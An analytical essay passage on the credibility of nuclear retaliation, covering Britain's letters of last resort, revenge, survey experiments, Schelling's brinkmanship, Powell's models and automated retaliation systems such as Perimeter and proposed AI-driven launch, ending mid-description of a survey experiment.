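Britain has a procedure for the situation in the paradox. Each new prime minister handwrites identical letters to the commanders of the country's four nuclear missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay in safes on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

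According to *The Human Button*, a 2008 BBC radio documentary, a prime minister can tell the submarine's commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use their own judgement, or to put the submarine under an ally's command if possible. Peter Hennessy, the historian who presented the programme, has reported that before opening the letter, a commander checks, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. This check shows how little the crew might know about what was left of the country.

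Denis Healey, defence secretary from 1964 to 1970, was one of the ministers who would have decided whether to retaliate if the prime minister had been killed. He later said in the documentary that he would not have ordered retaliation. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, told Hennessy that he would have fired if it had become necessary, but that he could never have forgiven himself if he had survived.

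Neither statement proves what its author would have done. Healey spoke long after leaving office, when his answer could no longer weaken the deterrent, and Callaghan may have felt some duty to uphold it. Even if both men were right about themselves, Soviet leaders could not have known that at the time. Healey's reluctance was harmless as long as Moscow thought there was a few per cent chance that he would fire. The secrecy of the letters preserves this doubt, since not even the submarine's commander knows what is in the letter.

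### Revenge as a motive

A leader might also retaliate for revenge. In *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’* (2017), the political scientists Rose McDermott, Anthony Lopez and Peter Hatemi argue that the human desire for revenge makes the threat of a futile second strike credible. In their view, natural selection favoured this desire because people known to take revenge were attacked less often. But avengers strike back because they expect it to feel good, not to deter anyone, and this expectation overrides their judgement of what they stand to gain or lose. An enemy therefore cannot count on them to stop when revenge no longer serves a purpose.

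They distinguish measured retaliation, which comes from anger and aims to change the other side's behaviour, from revenge, which comes from hatred and aims to make the enemy suffer. Revenge is also indiscriminate, because avengers tend to hold every member of a hostile group responsible for what some members did. Lewis's complaint that nuclear vengeance would hit the wrong people would therefore not stop a vengeful leader.

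McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi review other people's research. Some studies found that reward centres in the brain become active when people consider retaliating, although in others most people felt worse after retaliating. Deterrence depends more on how people expect retaliation to feel than on whether they regret it afterwards. In a study of the Arab–Israeli conflict, making people angry increased their support for compromise, while making them feel hatred reduced it.

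None of the people in these studies had lost their country or had to decide whether to kill millions. The theory makes revenge after a nuclear attack plausible, but the claim that "few doubt" it would happen is too strong. Schell doubted it, and Healey said he would not have fired. McDermott and her co-authors also note that people excuse violence in the heat of the moment more readily than violence after a delay, and that Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia in 1914, six weeks after the assassination of its archduke, looked calculated. A submarine commander might open the letter only after a long silence, when the first rage had passed.

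But deterrence doesn't require revenge to be inevitable. If one leader in fifty would fire out of hatred and the attacker can't tell which ones would, the chance of retaliation is 2%, twice the threshold in the attack game. This claim is much more modest than theirs and easier to believe. It applies only to attackers who can be found and who fear punishment. Their claim also excludes terrorists with no "return address" and leaders willing to see their own state destroyed.

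### Experiments on willingness to retaliate

In *Testing the Firebreak* (2026), Lisa Koch, Kristyn Karl and Matthew Wells surveyed 2,000 adults in Pakistan and 4,155 in India about an imaginary war over Kashmir. In the scenario, the rival country struck a military base in the respondent's homeland with either a conventional bomb or a small nuclear one, and the number of deaths was the same in both versions. Many respondents then chose between conventional, small nuclear and large nuclear strikes in return.

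About half of Pakistanis chose a nuclear response after a conventional attack, and about three-quarters did after a nuclear attack, including 31% who chose the large weapon. In India, roughly 70% chose a nuclear response whichever weapon Pakistan had used. These estimates cover people who correctly remembered what kind of attack they had been told about.

The figures are high, but they do not show how many people would retaliate after losing everything. Both countries in the scenario were still largely intact, so a response might have protected something. Respondents also had to choose some kind of strike, so the survey could not count those who would rather have done nothing. Lauren Sukin and Sam Seitz of the University of Oxford have designed a survey that asks Americans about conceding as well as retaliating after attacks on the United States, some of them nuclear.

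Other surveys suggest that the desire to punish matters. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), by Paul Slovic, Rose McDermott and colleagues, reports experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which people with strongly punitive attitudes were more likely to support nuclear strikes. But the scenario was American first use against Iran, not retaliation. People who would use nuclear weapons to save American troops may also be more willing to avenge American cities, but the study did not test this.

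People may be less willing to avenge someone else. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Public Awareness of Nuclear Winter and Implications for Escalation Control* (2023) reported strong reluctance to support nuclear retaliation for a hypothetical Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine. This fits Kroon's suspicion that anger on an ally's behalf fades on reflection, although fear of a wider war could explain the reluctance equally well.

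The public would not decide whether to retaliate, and politicians may not follow public opinion. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment with British parliamentarians and with government employees in Britain and the United States. One scenario asked about nuclear retaliation for a North Korean nuclear strike, and the researchers varied how much of the public supported it. Public support influenced the British government employees but had no statistically significant effect on the American employees or the parliamentarians.

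The wording of the options can also change people's answers. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (2025) describes a survey experiment by the political scientist Sharon Weiner. More people declined to launch when "don't launch" was a listed option than when the list contained only strikes, although they could refuse in either case. If one added option changes the result, a survey cannot show how likely a real leader would be to fire. Surveys can still be evidence against an attacker's 99% confidence that nobody would retaliate, because some people choose to do so in nearly every version of these studies.

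Weiner and the physicist Moritz Kütt also tried to reproduce some of the pressure of a real decision. In their virtual-reality simulation, the Nuclear Biscuit, the participant plays a US president who has about 15 minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (SGS) says the participants in late 2021 were Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington. Kütt told a reporter that the great majority chose one of the three strike options on offer, according to *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a newspaper article reprinted by ISPR.

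These participants were reacting to a warning, so they did not know whether the attack was real, and their own missiles were still at risk of being destroyed. A president deciding after an attack would have more time but less left to save. The reporter, who also tried the simulation, rejected all three options and ordered a strike on Russia's remaining arsenal, to be launched only after the first missiles had landed and the attack was confirmed. That is close to the kind of counterattack Lewis thought might be right.

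## Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

In the preceding calculations, the attacker hesitated because it could not tell what the defender would decide. Schelling saw that a state can make an enemy hesitate even when nobody doubts what it would choose. The protector that would lose 30 points if its ally fell and 1000 in a nuclear war would never choose the war, and its enemies know this. But it might accept a 1% chance of war to save the ally, because the average loss from that risk is only 10 points. If it can take a step that really creates such a chance, the enemy has to take the step seriously.

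Schelling set out this idea in two chapters of *The Strategy of Conflict* and developed it in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He began with the narrower question of why anyone would threaten punishment that was less than certain.

### Threats with a lottery attached

The size of a threat matters a great deal when the threat fails, because that is the only time it has to be carried out. If I threaten to blow us both up with a grenade when a threat of tear gas would have been enough, you will probably comply, and I will never have to use the grenade. But the threat may fail because you mind the punishment less than I supposed, do not hear the threat, or can no longer comply.

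Schelling's remedy is to threaten only a chance of punishment. In his model, if the target complies, the threatener gets 1 and the target gets 0. If the target defies the threat and goes unpunished, the threatener gets 0 and the target gets 1. If the target is punished, the threatener gets −*Y* and the target gets −*X*. By the formula in the previous section, the target does better to comply if the probability of punishment, *π*, is greater than 1/(1 + *X*).

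Now let *P* be the chance that the threat fails for reasons unrelated to its size. The threat is worth

(1 − *P*) − *PπY*

to the threatener, who should therefore keep *π* just above the threshold. Suppose that *X* and *Y* are both 100 and *P* is 5%. A threat of certain punishment is worth 0.95 − 5, or −4.05, which is worse than making no threat and getting 0. A threat of a 2% chance of punishment still exceeds the threshold of about 1%, and it is worth 0.95 − 0.1, or 0.85.

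The calculation assumes that a bigger threat would not have prevented any of the failures. Schelling compares this to assuming that burglars either steal for money and are deterred by the risk of prison, or steal for fun and are not. If burglars differ by degrees, a higher chance of punishment deters more of them, and whoever makes the threat has to weigh the added deterrence against the harm done if the threat fails.

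A lottery makes a threat smaller but no more credible. The model assumes that the threatener will act on the result of the draw. If the result is punishment, carrying it out means choosing −100 over 0, and backward induction predicts that the threatener won't do it, as in the attack game.

One of Schelling's examples avoids this difficulty. A hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who floors the accelerator and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver never has to choose to crash, because driving fast may cause a crash whether he wants one or not. For this to work, some speeds must be dangerous without being certainly fatal. If the car were safe below sixty and sure to skid at exactly sixty, speeding would be useless as a threat. The driver also has to share the danger from the moment he makes the threat, since the hitchhiker needs time to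 understand and comply.

### An outcome that nobody fully controls

If a government says only that it *may* go to war over some provocation, its enemy will guess that it would prefer peace when the time came. Schelling thought such a threat could still work if the final decision was "not altogether under the threatener's control".

Schelling found the missing uncertainty in false alarms, mechanical failures, panic, the actions of third parties and each side's misreading of the other. A crisis that puts nuclear forces on alert makes war from these causes more likely. Soviet leaders who believed this had a reason to avoid crises, even if they were sure Washington would not deliberately start a war. Getting through one crisis without war would not prove them wrong, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not prove the game is safe.

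Schelling applied the idea to American troops in Europe. People usually thought of these troops as a trip wire, which would either set off a general war or fail to. He imagined a series of trip wires instead, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the daily probability of general war rose as the invader crossed one after another. Even a force that would lose the local battle could help deter an invasion, because fighting it might lead to general war.

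It is harder to make an enemy stop doing something than to keep them from starting. If my car blocks the road, you have to decide whether to collide with me. To make me move, you have to act first, and you cannot sensibly start a certain disaster. Schelling gives the example of a person in a rowing boat who says, "Row, or I'll drown us both". Nobody would believe this threat, but it is much more persuasive if the speaker starts rocking the boat.

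The ideal device for this purpose would be a box with a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. Its owner tells the enemy that the box will keep running until the enemy complies. The odds have to be low because the owner is in danger too. With a 1% chance each day, both sides would face nearly a 7% chance of war if the enemy took a week to comply.

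Real governments have no such box, but Schelling thought some of their actions could work the same way. He imagined a European country with a few nuclear missiles telling the Soviet Union to leave Hungary. Moscow would ignore a threat of all-out attack, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The country might instead send one missile a day over Soviet territory, set to explode at random if nobody shot it down. The country would still be doing everything it could to avoid total war, but neither government could be confident of preventing one.

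### Two climbers on a slope

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling compared two nuclear powers to climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would fall. But in the retelling by political scientists Pauly and McDermott, either can step closer to the edge, stand on one foot or dance on loose gravel. Schelling had described the brink in 1960 as a curved slope that gets steeper further down, with no sharp edge where a person could stop and decide whether to jump. Brinkmanship means going down that slope on purpose, raising the shared risk of disaster until the other side gives way.

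Suppose A and B are in a dispute. A would lose 10 points by conceding, B would lose 5, and each would lose 1000 in a nuclear war. A cannot credibly threaten to start the war, because it would lose 1000 points to avoid losing 10. But a 0.7% risk of war is an average loss of only 7 points for A, so A would rather run that risk than concede. A will run a total risk of up to 1% to get its way, and B will run up to 0.5%.

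| Total risk of war | Expected loss from running it | A (loses 10 by conceding) | B (loses 5 by conceding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3 | Would hold out | Would hold out |
| 0.7% | 7 | Would hold out | Would give way |
| 1.2% | 12 | Would give way | Would give way |

Any risk between 0.5% and 1% makes B give way while A is still willing to continue. A prevails because it has more at stake, even though each side is equally able to destroy the other.

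The dispute then becomes a competition in risk-taking. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, describes states raising the risk until one finds it too high or events go out of control. At each step, a state can quit or hang on a little longer in the hope that the other will quit. Some scholars took this to mean that leaders must be eager for danger, and treated the caution of real leaders as evidence against the theory. Powell replies that leaders who are very reluctant to raise the risk can still raise it if they are even more reluctant to back down.

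### When neither side knows the other's limit

Powell defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk it would run to prevail. In the example, A's resolve is 1% and B's is 0.5%. If both sides know this, there is no crisis. B can see that A will outlast it, so it gives way before either has run any risk. B would do the same if it knew only that A was more resolute. Crises happen when each side thinks it may outlast the other.

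Suppose B does not know whether A would lose 10 points or only 2 by conceding, and thinks the two equally likely. B can take a step that creates a 0.25% risk of war if A holds out. For A, that risk is an expected loss of 2.5 points, so A will concede at once if it would lose only 2 by doing so. If A would lose 10, it will hold out, and B will have to concede after running the risk, for a total expected loss of about 7.5. B's expected loss from taking the step is half of that, or about 3.75, compared with 5 for conceding immediately, so B takes the step. If A then holds out, both sides run a risk of nuclear war in a dispute that B loses anyway, even though neither has behaved irrationally.

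Powell (1987), in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, modelled a crisis as a sequence of moves by states with incomplete information, which gave the idea of resolve a firmer basis in game theory. Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, made each state uncertain about the other and found it misleading to call brinkmanship a contest of resolve, because the more resolute state may lose and greater resolve can even make a state less likely to win.

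In the example, A could lose through pessimism. A would run a 1% risk if it were sure of winning. But suppose A thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that B will give way after A's next step, and plans to concede if B does not. The step is then worth a risk of only about 0.1%. If every available step is riskier than that, A concedes, even though B's limit was half of A's.

Military strength plays almost no part in a crisis in these models. Powell tried to correct this in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), where a challenger that uses more force puts more pressure on its opponent but also makes nuclear war more likely. Powell found that the challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* also models states that may fight a conventional war knowing it could accidentally become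 nuclear.

*Threading the Needle* (2025) offers a rival theory that treats the risk of escalation mainly as a problem for the state applying the pressure. In this theory, a state can coerce a nuclear-armed enemy if it has a conventional operation that would succeed without crossing the thresholds at which the state fears escalation. The enemy then gives way because it expects to lose something on the battlefield. In Schelling's theory, a state that expects to lose the battle can still prevail, because the enemy fears what the fighting could lead to.

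### Limited retaliation

Powell notes that strategists had another answer to the credibility problem, though it attracted much less attention. A state could destroy something its enemy values, perhaps a single city, and threaten to continue until the enemy complied. Schelling mentions that journalists had occasionally suggested the United States might "take out" one Soviet city a day until an invading Soviet army withdrew.

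Suppose A and B each lose 3 points in every round of limited strikes. A would go through three rounds, losing 9 points, to avoid losing 10 by conceding. B would go through only one, because it would lose 6 points in two rounds but only 5 by conceding. A can therefore outlast B, as it did in the competition in risk-taking. But here the leaders deliberately choose every strike, and each round brings certain damage instead of a small chance of total destruction.

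The strikes also have to stay limited. According to Pauly and McDermott, Powell argued in 1985 that they would if leaders kept control and escalated only when it was rational. Schelling was less confident, because nobody quite knows what happens after one country explodes a nuclear weapon in another. He thought even a limited reprisal would carry some risk of all-out war, and that the enemy would feel this risk as well as the direct damage.

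### Before the disaster and after it

Schelling's idea solves the protector's problem. A state that would never choose a mutual disaster can credibly threaten to risk one, because it only has to choose the risk. This works while the enemy can still give way and the state making the threat still has something to save. Schelling described the purpose of such threats as "deterrence *ex ante*, not revenge *ex post*".

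Once a state has suffered a devastating first strike in the attack game, the enemy can no longer call off the attack. If the defender then left retaliation to chance, with a 1% probability of firing, its expected payoff would fall from −100 to −100.1, and it would gain nothing in return.

The possibility that weapons will go off in the confusion may help deter a first strike, but it gives the leaders who survive one no reason to fire.

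The worked example also assumes that someone would retaliate, since it assigns both A and B a loss of 1000 if war breaks out. Suppose that events run out of control and A devastates B in a single strike. If B then reasons like the defender in the attack game, it does not retaliate, and A escapes largely unharmed. Such a war is a disaster for both only if B retaliates after retaliation has become pointless. Schelling could answer that a nuclear war might escalate in stages, with each side still having something to protect at every stage. That is plausible for a limited war in Europe, but much less so for a sudden all-out strike triggered by a false alarm.

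### Who decides after the accident?

In a related objection published in the winter of 2022–23, Pauly and McDermott argue that if both sides decide rationally, the chance of an all-out nuclear exchange should be zero. An accident does not normally start a nuclear war by itself, because somebody has to decide how to respond to it. The exception would be a machine that retaliates without waiting for a decision.

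The main example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A confused American pilot flew a U-2 spy plane into Soviet airspace, Soviet forces shot down another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and there were several false warnings of missiles. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev could still decide what to do next, although neither had chosen any of these events.

*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023) continued the debate in a series of short essays. Pauly and McDermott's essay adds ledges to Schelling's cliff. A climber who slips lands on a lower ledge, perhaps injured, and can still decide whether to climb back or go further down. Jumping into the abyss would be irrational from any ledge.

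If leaders keep this choice, the chance must come from something else, which Pauly and McDermott identify as human psychology. Accidents matter because people may overreact to them. Leaders under pressure may also lose control of themselves. Anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of victory, while fear makes them more cautious. Subordinates may also disobey orders. In 1944, Arthur Harris kept bombing German cities after his superior told him to concentrate on oil and transport. A leader who gives commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons takes a similar chance, but the possible destruction is far greater.

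On this account, a threat can leave something to chance even when a leader keeps full control of the weapons, because nobody can be sure how that leader will react. Pauly and McDermott suggest that Vladimir Putin may not know in advance where his red lines in Ukraine are or what he would do if someone crossed them.

Pauly and McDermott's complaint that Schelling's theory "discounts humans" is only partly fair. He listed panic and madness among the causes of inadvertent war, and he wrote that a decision in a crisis might depend on who happened to be in the room and on the limits of leaders' intellects and emotions. But he treated these as imperfections in how governments work, and he looked for chance outside the threatener's control. Pauly and McDermott argue that the leader doesn't have to lose control, because the leader's own choice can be the source of uncertainty.

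This makes the threat easier to explain but harder to use. Suppose A's pressure humiliates B, so that B would now lose 15 points by conceding instead of 5. B's limit rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, which is higher than A's, so B is now the stronger side. B's pride affects how B responds to a mechanical failure, though not the chance of one.

Other contributors to the debate wondered whether brinkmanship works at all. Joshua Rovner raised the possibility that such threats neither win concessions nor cause escalation. Janice Gross Stein pointed out that the United States did not answer Putin's nuclear threats with its own, but tried to reduce uncertainty by warning Russia that using a tactical nuclear weapon would bring a severe conventional response. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser, whom Pauly and McDermott cite, go further and write of a "brinkmanship myth". One reason for doubt is that leaders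 in crises try hard to keep control, so deliberate threats of this kind may be rare.

### Did events run out of control in 1914?

The theory of inadvertent war relies heavily on the example of July 1914, when, according to a familiar account, Europe's military preparations swept its statesmen into a war they could no longer stop. The historian Marc Trachtenberg attacked this account at the end of the Cold War and, as Hymans recounts, found remarkably little evidence for it. After weeks of stressful negotiations, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up on peace and let events take their course, which Trachtenberg called "an abdication of control".

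He also thought the familiar account was dangerous, because leaders have a strong reason to be careful when they expect later generations to hold them responsible, and they can use talk of impersonal forces as an excuse. Historians and political scientists still disagree about his reading of the July crisis.

But Trachtenberg's earlier research on the Cuban crisis partly supports Schelling. Powell quotes his conclusion that leading officials believed nuclear war could start without a cold-blooded decision by either side. They were willing to accept some risk of it, and the Americans consciously used that risk to influence Soviet choices.

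These findings are compatible because deterrence depends on what leaders believe. Fear of losing control can make a leader give way even if no war has ever begun that way. But if Trachtenberg is right about 1914, some of that fear may rest on a mistaken account of how the war began. A leader who shared his view of the July crisis might be harder to frighten with the risk of accidental war, though not necessarily with the risk that an opponent would act out of anger or exhaustion.

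### An application to Taiwan

Seibt (2026), a US Army strategist, proposes using Schelling's idea to deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. China's forces are growing stronger, and observers increasingly doubt that the United States could or would defend the island. Seibt argues that Beijing would still have to fear a war that nobody could keep limited. The fighting might draw in Japan and South Korea or become nuclear. Even a low probability of nuclear war could deter an attack that China expected to win locally.

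The worked example shows a difficulty with this proposal, which is that the side with more at stake will run the greater risk. Seibt stresses how much unification matters to the Chinese Communist Party. Suppose that China would gain 20 points by taking Taiwan, that the United States would lose 10 if Taiwan fell, and that a nuclear war would be a loss of 1000 for each of them. A 1.5% risk of nuclear war would not stop China, but it is already more than the United States would choose to run. Seibt acknowledges that some analysts expect China to use the same tactic, perhaps by threatening to strike the American homeland to make the United States back down.

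The United States has an advantage because it is trying to prevent an attack, so China would have to move first. If American forces were already in the way, an invasion might create a risk well above 2% before Washington had decided anything. That risk could deter Beijing even though Washington would not have chosen to run it. But it would not deter Chinese leaders who were confident that they could win quickly and control escalation. Seibt calls reliance on it "deeply unsatisfying and ultimately unsustainable".

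## Making retaliation automatic

The exception that Pauly and McDermott allowed, a machine that retaliates without waiting for a decision, would solve the defender's problem in the attack game. Suppose the defender can switch on such a machine before the attacker moves, and it is certain to fire if there is an attack. The attacker then gets −1000 by attacking and 0 by holding back, so it holds back and the defender gets 0. If the defender leaves the machine off, the game goes as before and the defender gets −100, so by backward induction the defender switches it on.

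A machine that retaliates automatically is a form of precommitment that avoids the puzzles about intention. The defender makes its only decision before the attack, when the decision can still help deter it, so it never has to intend something it will later have reason not to do. Kavka counted such machines among his retaliation-agents. The drawback is that nobody can stop the machine, even when it is about to retaliate by mistake.

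### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn described an extreme form of automatic retaliation in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a device, buried deep underground, that could destroy all human life. A computer would connect it to sensors across the United States and set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Kahn used this doomsday machine to test what strategists meant by a perfect deterrent, and did not want anyone to build it. He thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident and controllable.

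The doomsday machine would do well on most of this list, but Kahn rejected it because it was not controllable. Even if a failure was very unlikely, it would kill too many people, and nobody would have a chance to intervene. He then applied the same objection to ordinary deterrence, asking how many people it is acceptable to risk to prevent a surprise attack if it is unacceptable to risk everyone on earth.

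Kahn's device kills everyone and fires without a human decision, but a machine could do either without the other. In the attack game, only the automatic firing makes the threat credible. If the machine fired just the country's ordinary missiles, the attacker would still lose 1000 points, a hundred times what it could gain. Killing everyone else as well would add little deterrence but make a malfunction far more harmful.

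### Perimeter, or Dead Hand

The Soviet Union built a much less extreme system, called Perimeter and nicknamed Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe how it worked:

1. Someone had to activate the system.
2. Once active, it used a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If it detected an explosion, it checked for a working communications link to the Soviet leadership.
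4. If there was no link, it treated the leaders as dead and transferred the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

Perimeter still needed a human to decide whether to fire, so it was not strictly an automated launch system, which would need no further human decision once it was on. Schwartz and Horowitz call it semi-autonomous and note that it may still be active in some form.

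Perimeter mainly protected the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate, by making it much harder for an enemy to kill everyone entitled to order retaliation before they could give the order. It did less to guarantee that anyone would be willing to retaliate. The official in the bunker would know that a nuclear weapon had exploded and that Moscow was not responding, but under the attack game's payoffs would have no more reason to fire than the dead leaders would have had. A government could choose and train such officials for obedience, which would make retaliation more likely but not automatic.

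Suppose a first strike has a 90% chance of killing the whole leadership, and anyone left in charge, leader or official, has a 50% chance of firing. The chance of retaliation is then 5% without Perimeter, 50% with it, and nearly 100% with a fully automatic system. All three figures are well above the 1% or so that deters the attacker in the attack game. Going from 50% to nearly 100% matters only against an enemy that is unusually hard to deter, such as a government that already expects to be struck first.

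A system like Perimeter could make a hasty launch less likely. Leaders who are confident that someone will be able to retaliate after their deaths can wait when a warning comes in, instead of firing before the missiles land.

### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

In 2019 the defence analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States needed a Dead Hand of its own, and in a later article that it needed one more than ever. They pointed to hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones, which leave leaders less time to respond. An attack might cripple the American command system before anyone could order retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin proposed "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", as quoted in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of Schwartz and Horowitz's (2025) paper.

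The argument is strongest for a country whose forces might not survive a first strike, and the United States is not in that situation. Its submarines at sea do not have to fire within minutes. The government can also authorize other people in advance to launch if the president is killed. Schwartz and Horowitz say American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave such authority in various circumstances. Britain's letters of last resort serve a similar purpose. These arrangements leave some doubt about whether anyone would fire, as Perimeter did.

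Most people who see a role for AI in nuclear forces still would not let it decide whether to launch. In 2021, Jessica Cox and Heather Williams thought that AI could improve early warning and find weaknesses in a country's own command system, but they insisted that accountable humans had to make the moral judgement about using nuclear weapons: "We cannot outsource nuclear decision-making." Someone who switches on an automatic system does make a judgement, but without knowing what the attack will look like or what retaliation would achieve. The president Lewis imagined, who had to work out after an attack whether firing would do any good, would have no say in whether to fire.

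Other objections concern reliability. Machine-learning systems need examples to learn from, and two nuclear-armed sides have never fought a nuclear war. Biased data is another danger. The Soviets used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, and they fed it mainly information that fitted what they already believed about American aggression. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, this bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

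An enemy might also hack the system, to disable it before attacking or to make it fire at someone else. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran war games with military officers, officials and academics in which some teams could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system. Many did so, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the teams with this advantage launched a nuclear attack. An automatic system meant to deter a first strike could therefore make one more likely if the enemy believed it could disable the system.

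### What the enemy has to believe

In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a deranged American general orders an attack on the Soviet Union, which has built a doomsday machine but not yet announced it. Dr. Strangelove complains that a secret machine deters nobody. Perimeter had the same shortcoming. Moscow did not announce it during the Cold War, and the Western public learned of it only in the early 1990s. Unless American intelligence had discovered it, Perimeter could have done little to deter Washington, though it may have reassured Soviet leaders.

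Announcing a machine does not make people believe in it. A fake machine would deter as well as a real one if the enemy believed in it, and it could not start a war by accident, so a sensible government might prefer the fake. The enemy can work this out too. Schwartz and Horowitz think belief will depend on the stakes, the country's technical ability and how much risk its leaders seem willing to take. A government could make its claim more convincing by testing the system where others can see, making public statements that would be embarrassing to retract, or warning the target privately.

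In the attack game, however, if a real machine would certainly fire, the attacker is deterred once it thinks there is even slightly more than a 1% chance that the machine exists and is switched on.

The hardest design problem is whether leaders can override the machine. If they can switch it off after an attack, the original problem remains, because the attacker can expect them to do so. If they cannot, they have no way to stop it after a false alarm. Perimeter illustrates one way of dealing with this problem. It checked the communications link to the leaders and transferred authority only once they had gone silent. This arrangement preserves deterrence against an enemy who plans to kill the leaders, but it does not help against one who leaves them alive and expects them to see that retaliation is pointless.

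### False alarms

The attack game leaves out false alarms. We can add them by assuming that an accidental nuclear war is as bad for the defender as a devastating attack, a loss of 100 points. We also ignore the small extra loss from retaliation. The machine is then worth having only if it reduces the chance of an attack by more than it raises the chance of an accidental war.

Automatic retaliation is harder to justify when ordinary deterrence already works well. A hypothetical machine with a 0.1% chance each year of firing by mistake has a nearly 4% chance of doing so over forty years. If a country would otherwise face a 0.2% yearly risk of attack, and the machine removes that risk completely, the total danger falls by half. But if the country's submarines have already cut the yearly risk of attack to 0.05%, the same machine doubles the danger.

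Nobody knows the true rate of false alarms, but early-warning systems have produced them. In the best-known case, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet system falsely indicated that the United States had launched several intercontinental missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a malfunction. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, a 2024 article in War on the Rocks, that the number of missiles seemed suspiciously low to him and that early-warning radars had not detected them. They say he reported a malfunction, while Schwartz and Horowitz say he chose not to pass the warning up the chain of command. If he had reported an attack, Soviet leaders might have ordered retaliation.

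Petrov relied on his understanding of what an American first strike would be like. A programmer could turn that into a rule, such as ignoring attacks by fewer than twenty missiles. But somebody would have to think of the rule before the false alarm, and an enemy who discovered it could attack with nineteen missiles.

Keeping a person in Petrov's role does not remove the danger. People tend to trust computers too much, which is known as automation bias, so another officer might believe a false alarm.

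Perimeter, as described above, would not have reacted to the 1983 alarm, since it required explosions and a lost link rather than a satellite warning. Waiting for explosions removes the most common kind of false alarm, but the system then has to survive the attack, and Lowther and McGiffin feared that the command system would not. A machine that fires before the missiles arrive avoids this problem, but it has to act on warnings, so a false alarm like the one Petrov faced could trigger a launch.

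### Retaliation as a classification problem

Any system for deciding on retaliation can fail to respond to a real attack or respond to one that never happened. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) studies the trade-off between these errors, using methods that engineers use for radar signals and doctors use for medical tests. It models an imaginary alliance that owns its weapons jointly and votes on whether to use them, but the arithmetic would be the same for a machine with several sensors.

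In the model, each alliance member has some probability of voting to retaliate after a real attack, and a smaller probability of doing so when there has been none. The alliance retaliates if enough members vote for it. One of Aambø's cases has four members, each with an 85% chance of voting to retaliate after a real attack and a 5% chance otherwise. If they vote independently, the results are as follows.

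| Votes needed | Chance of retaliating after a real attack | Chance of retaliating when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.95% | 18.5% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 0.05% |
| 4 | 52.2% | 0.0006% |

Aambø prefers the rule with the largest gap between the last two columns, which here requires two votes. Aambø calls this majority rule, although two out of four is only half. Averaged over thirteen sets of probabilities, a two-vote rule leads to retaliation after 92% of real attacks and in 12% of cases without an attack. Leaving control to a single member did worst of the arrangements tested, because nothing could correct that member's mistakes.

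Aambø concludes that deterrence would be quite credible, since with a 92% chance of retaliation an attack would be worthwhile only if the gain were about 11.5 times the possible loss. But choosing the rule with the largest gap treats a missed retaliation and a mistaken one as equally bad, which is hard to accept for nuclear weapons. In the attack game, retaliation only has to be about 1% likely to deter, so requiring all four votes is the better choice. That rule, the strictest in the table, still makes retaliation 52% likely, and it makes a mistaken strike over two thousand times less likely than the two-vote rule does.

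The 12% figure looks even worse given how rare real attacks are. If only one alarm in a thousand were real, a system with Aambø's average error rates would launch about 130 unprovoked strikes for every justified one.

Mistaken retaliation also weakens deterrence, much as frightening an enemy in a crisis does. If the attacker in the attack game has a 12% chance of being struck even when it stays peaceful, the chance of retaliation needed to deter it rises from about 1% to about 13%. A machine that always retaliated against real attacks would still be far above that threshold, but part of the threat it added would only offset the risk of mistaken strikes.

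The table assumes members make mistakes independently. Aambø admits this is unlikely in a real alliance, where members share intelligence and influence each other. Sensors can also fail together if they use the same software or misread the same event. Petrov could see that something was wrong because the radars did not depend on the satellites.

### Experiments on automated threats

Nobody has openly threatened an enemy with an automated launch system, so there is no historical record of whether such a threat would work. Schwartz and Horowitz tried to find out with three survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

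The researchers varied whether Putin would make the final decision to carry out the threat or Russian AI systems would launch automatically if they detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automatic version, that the system was on. They then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

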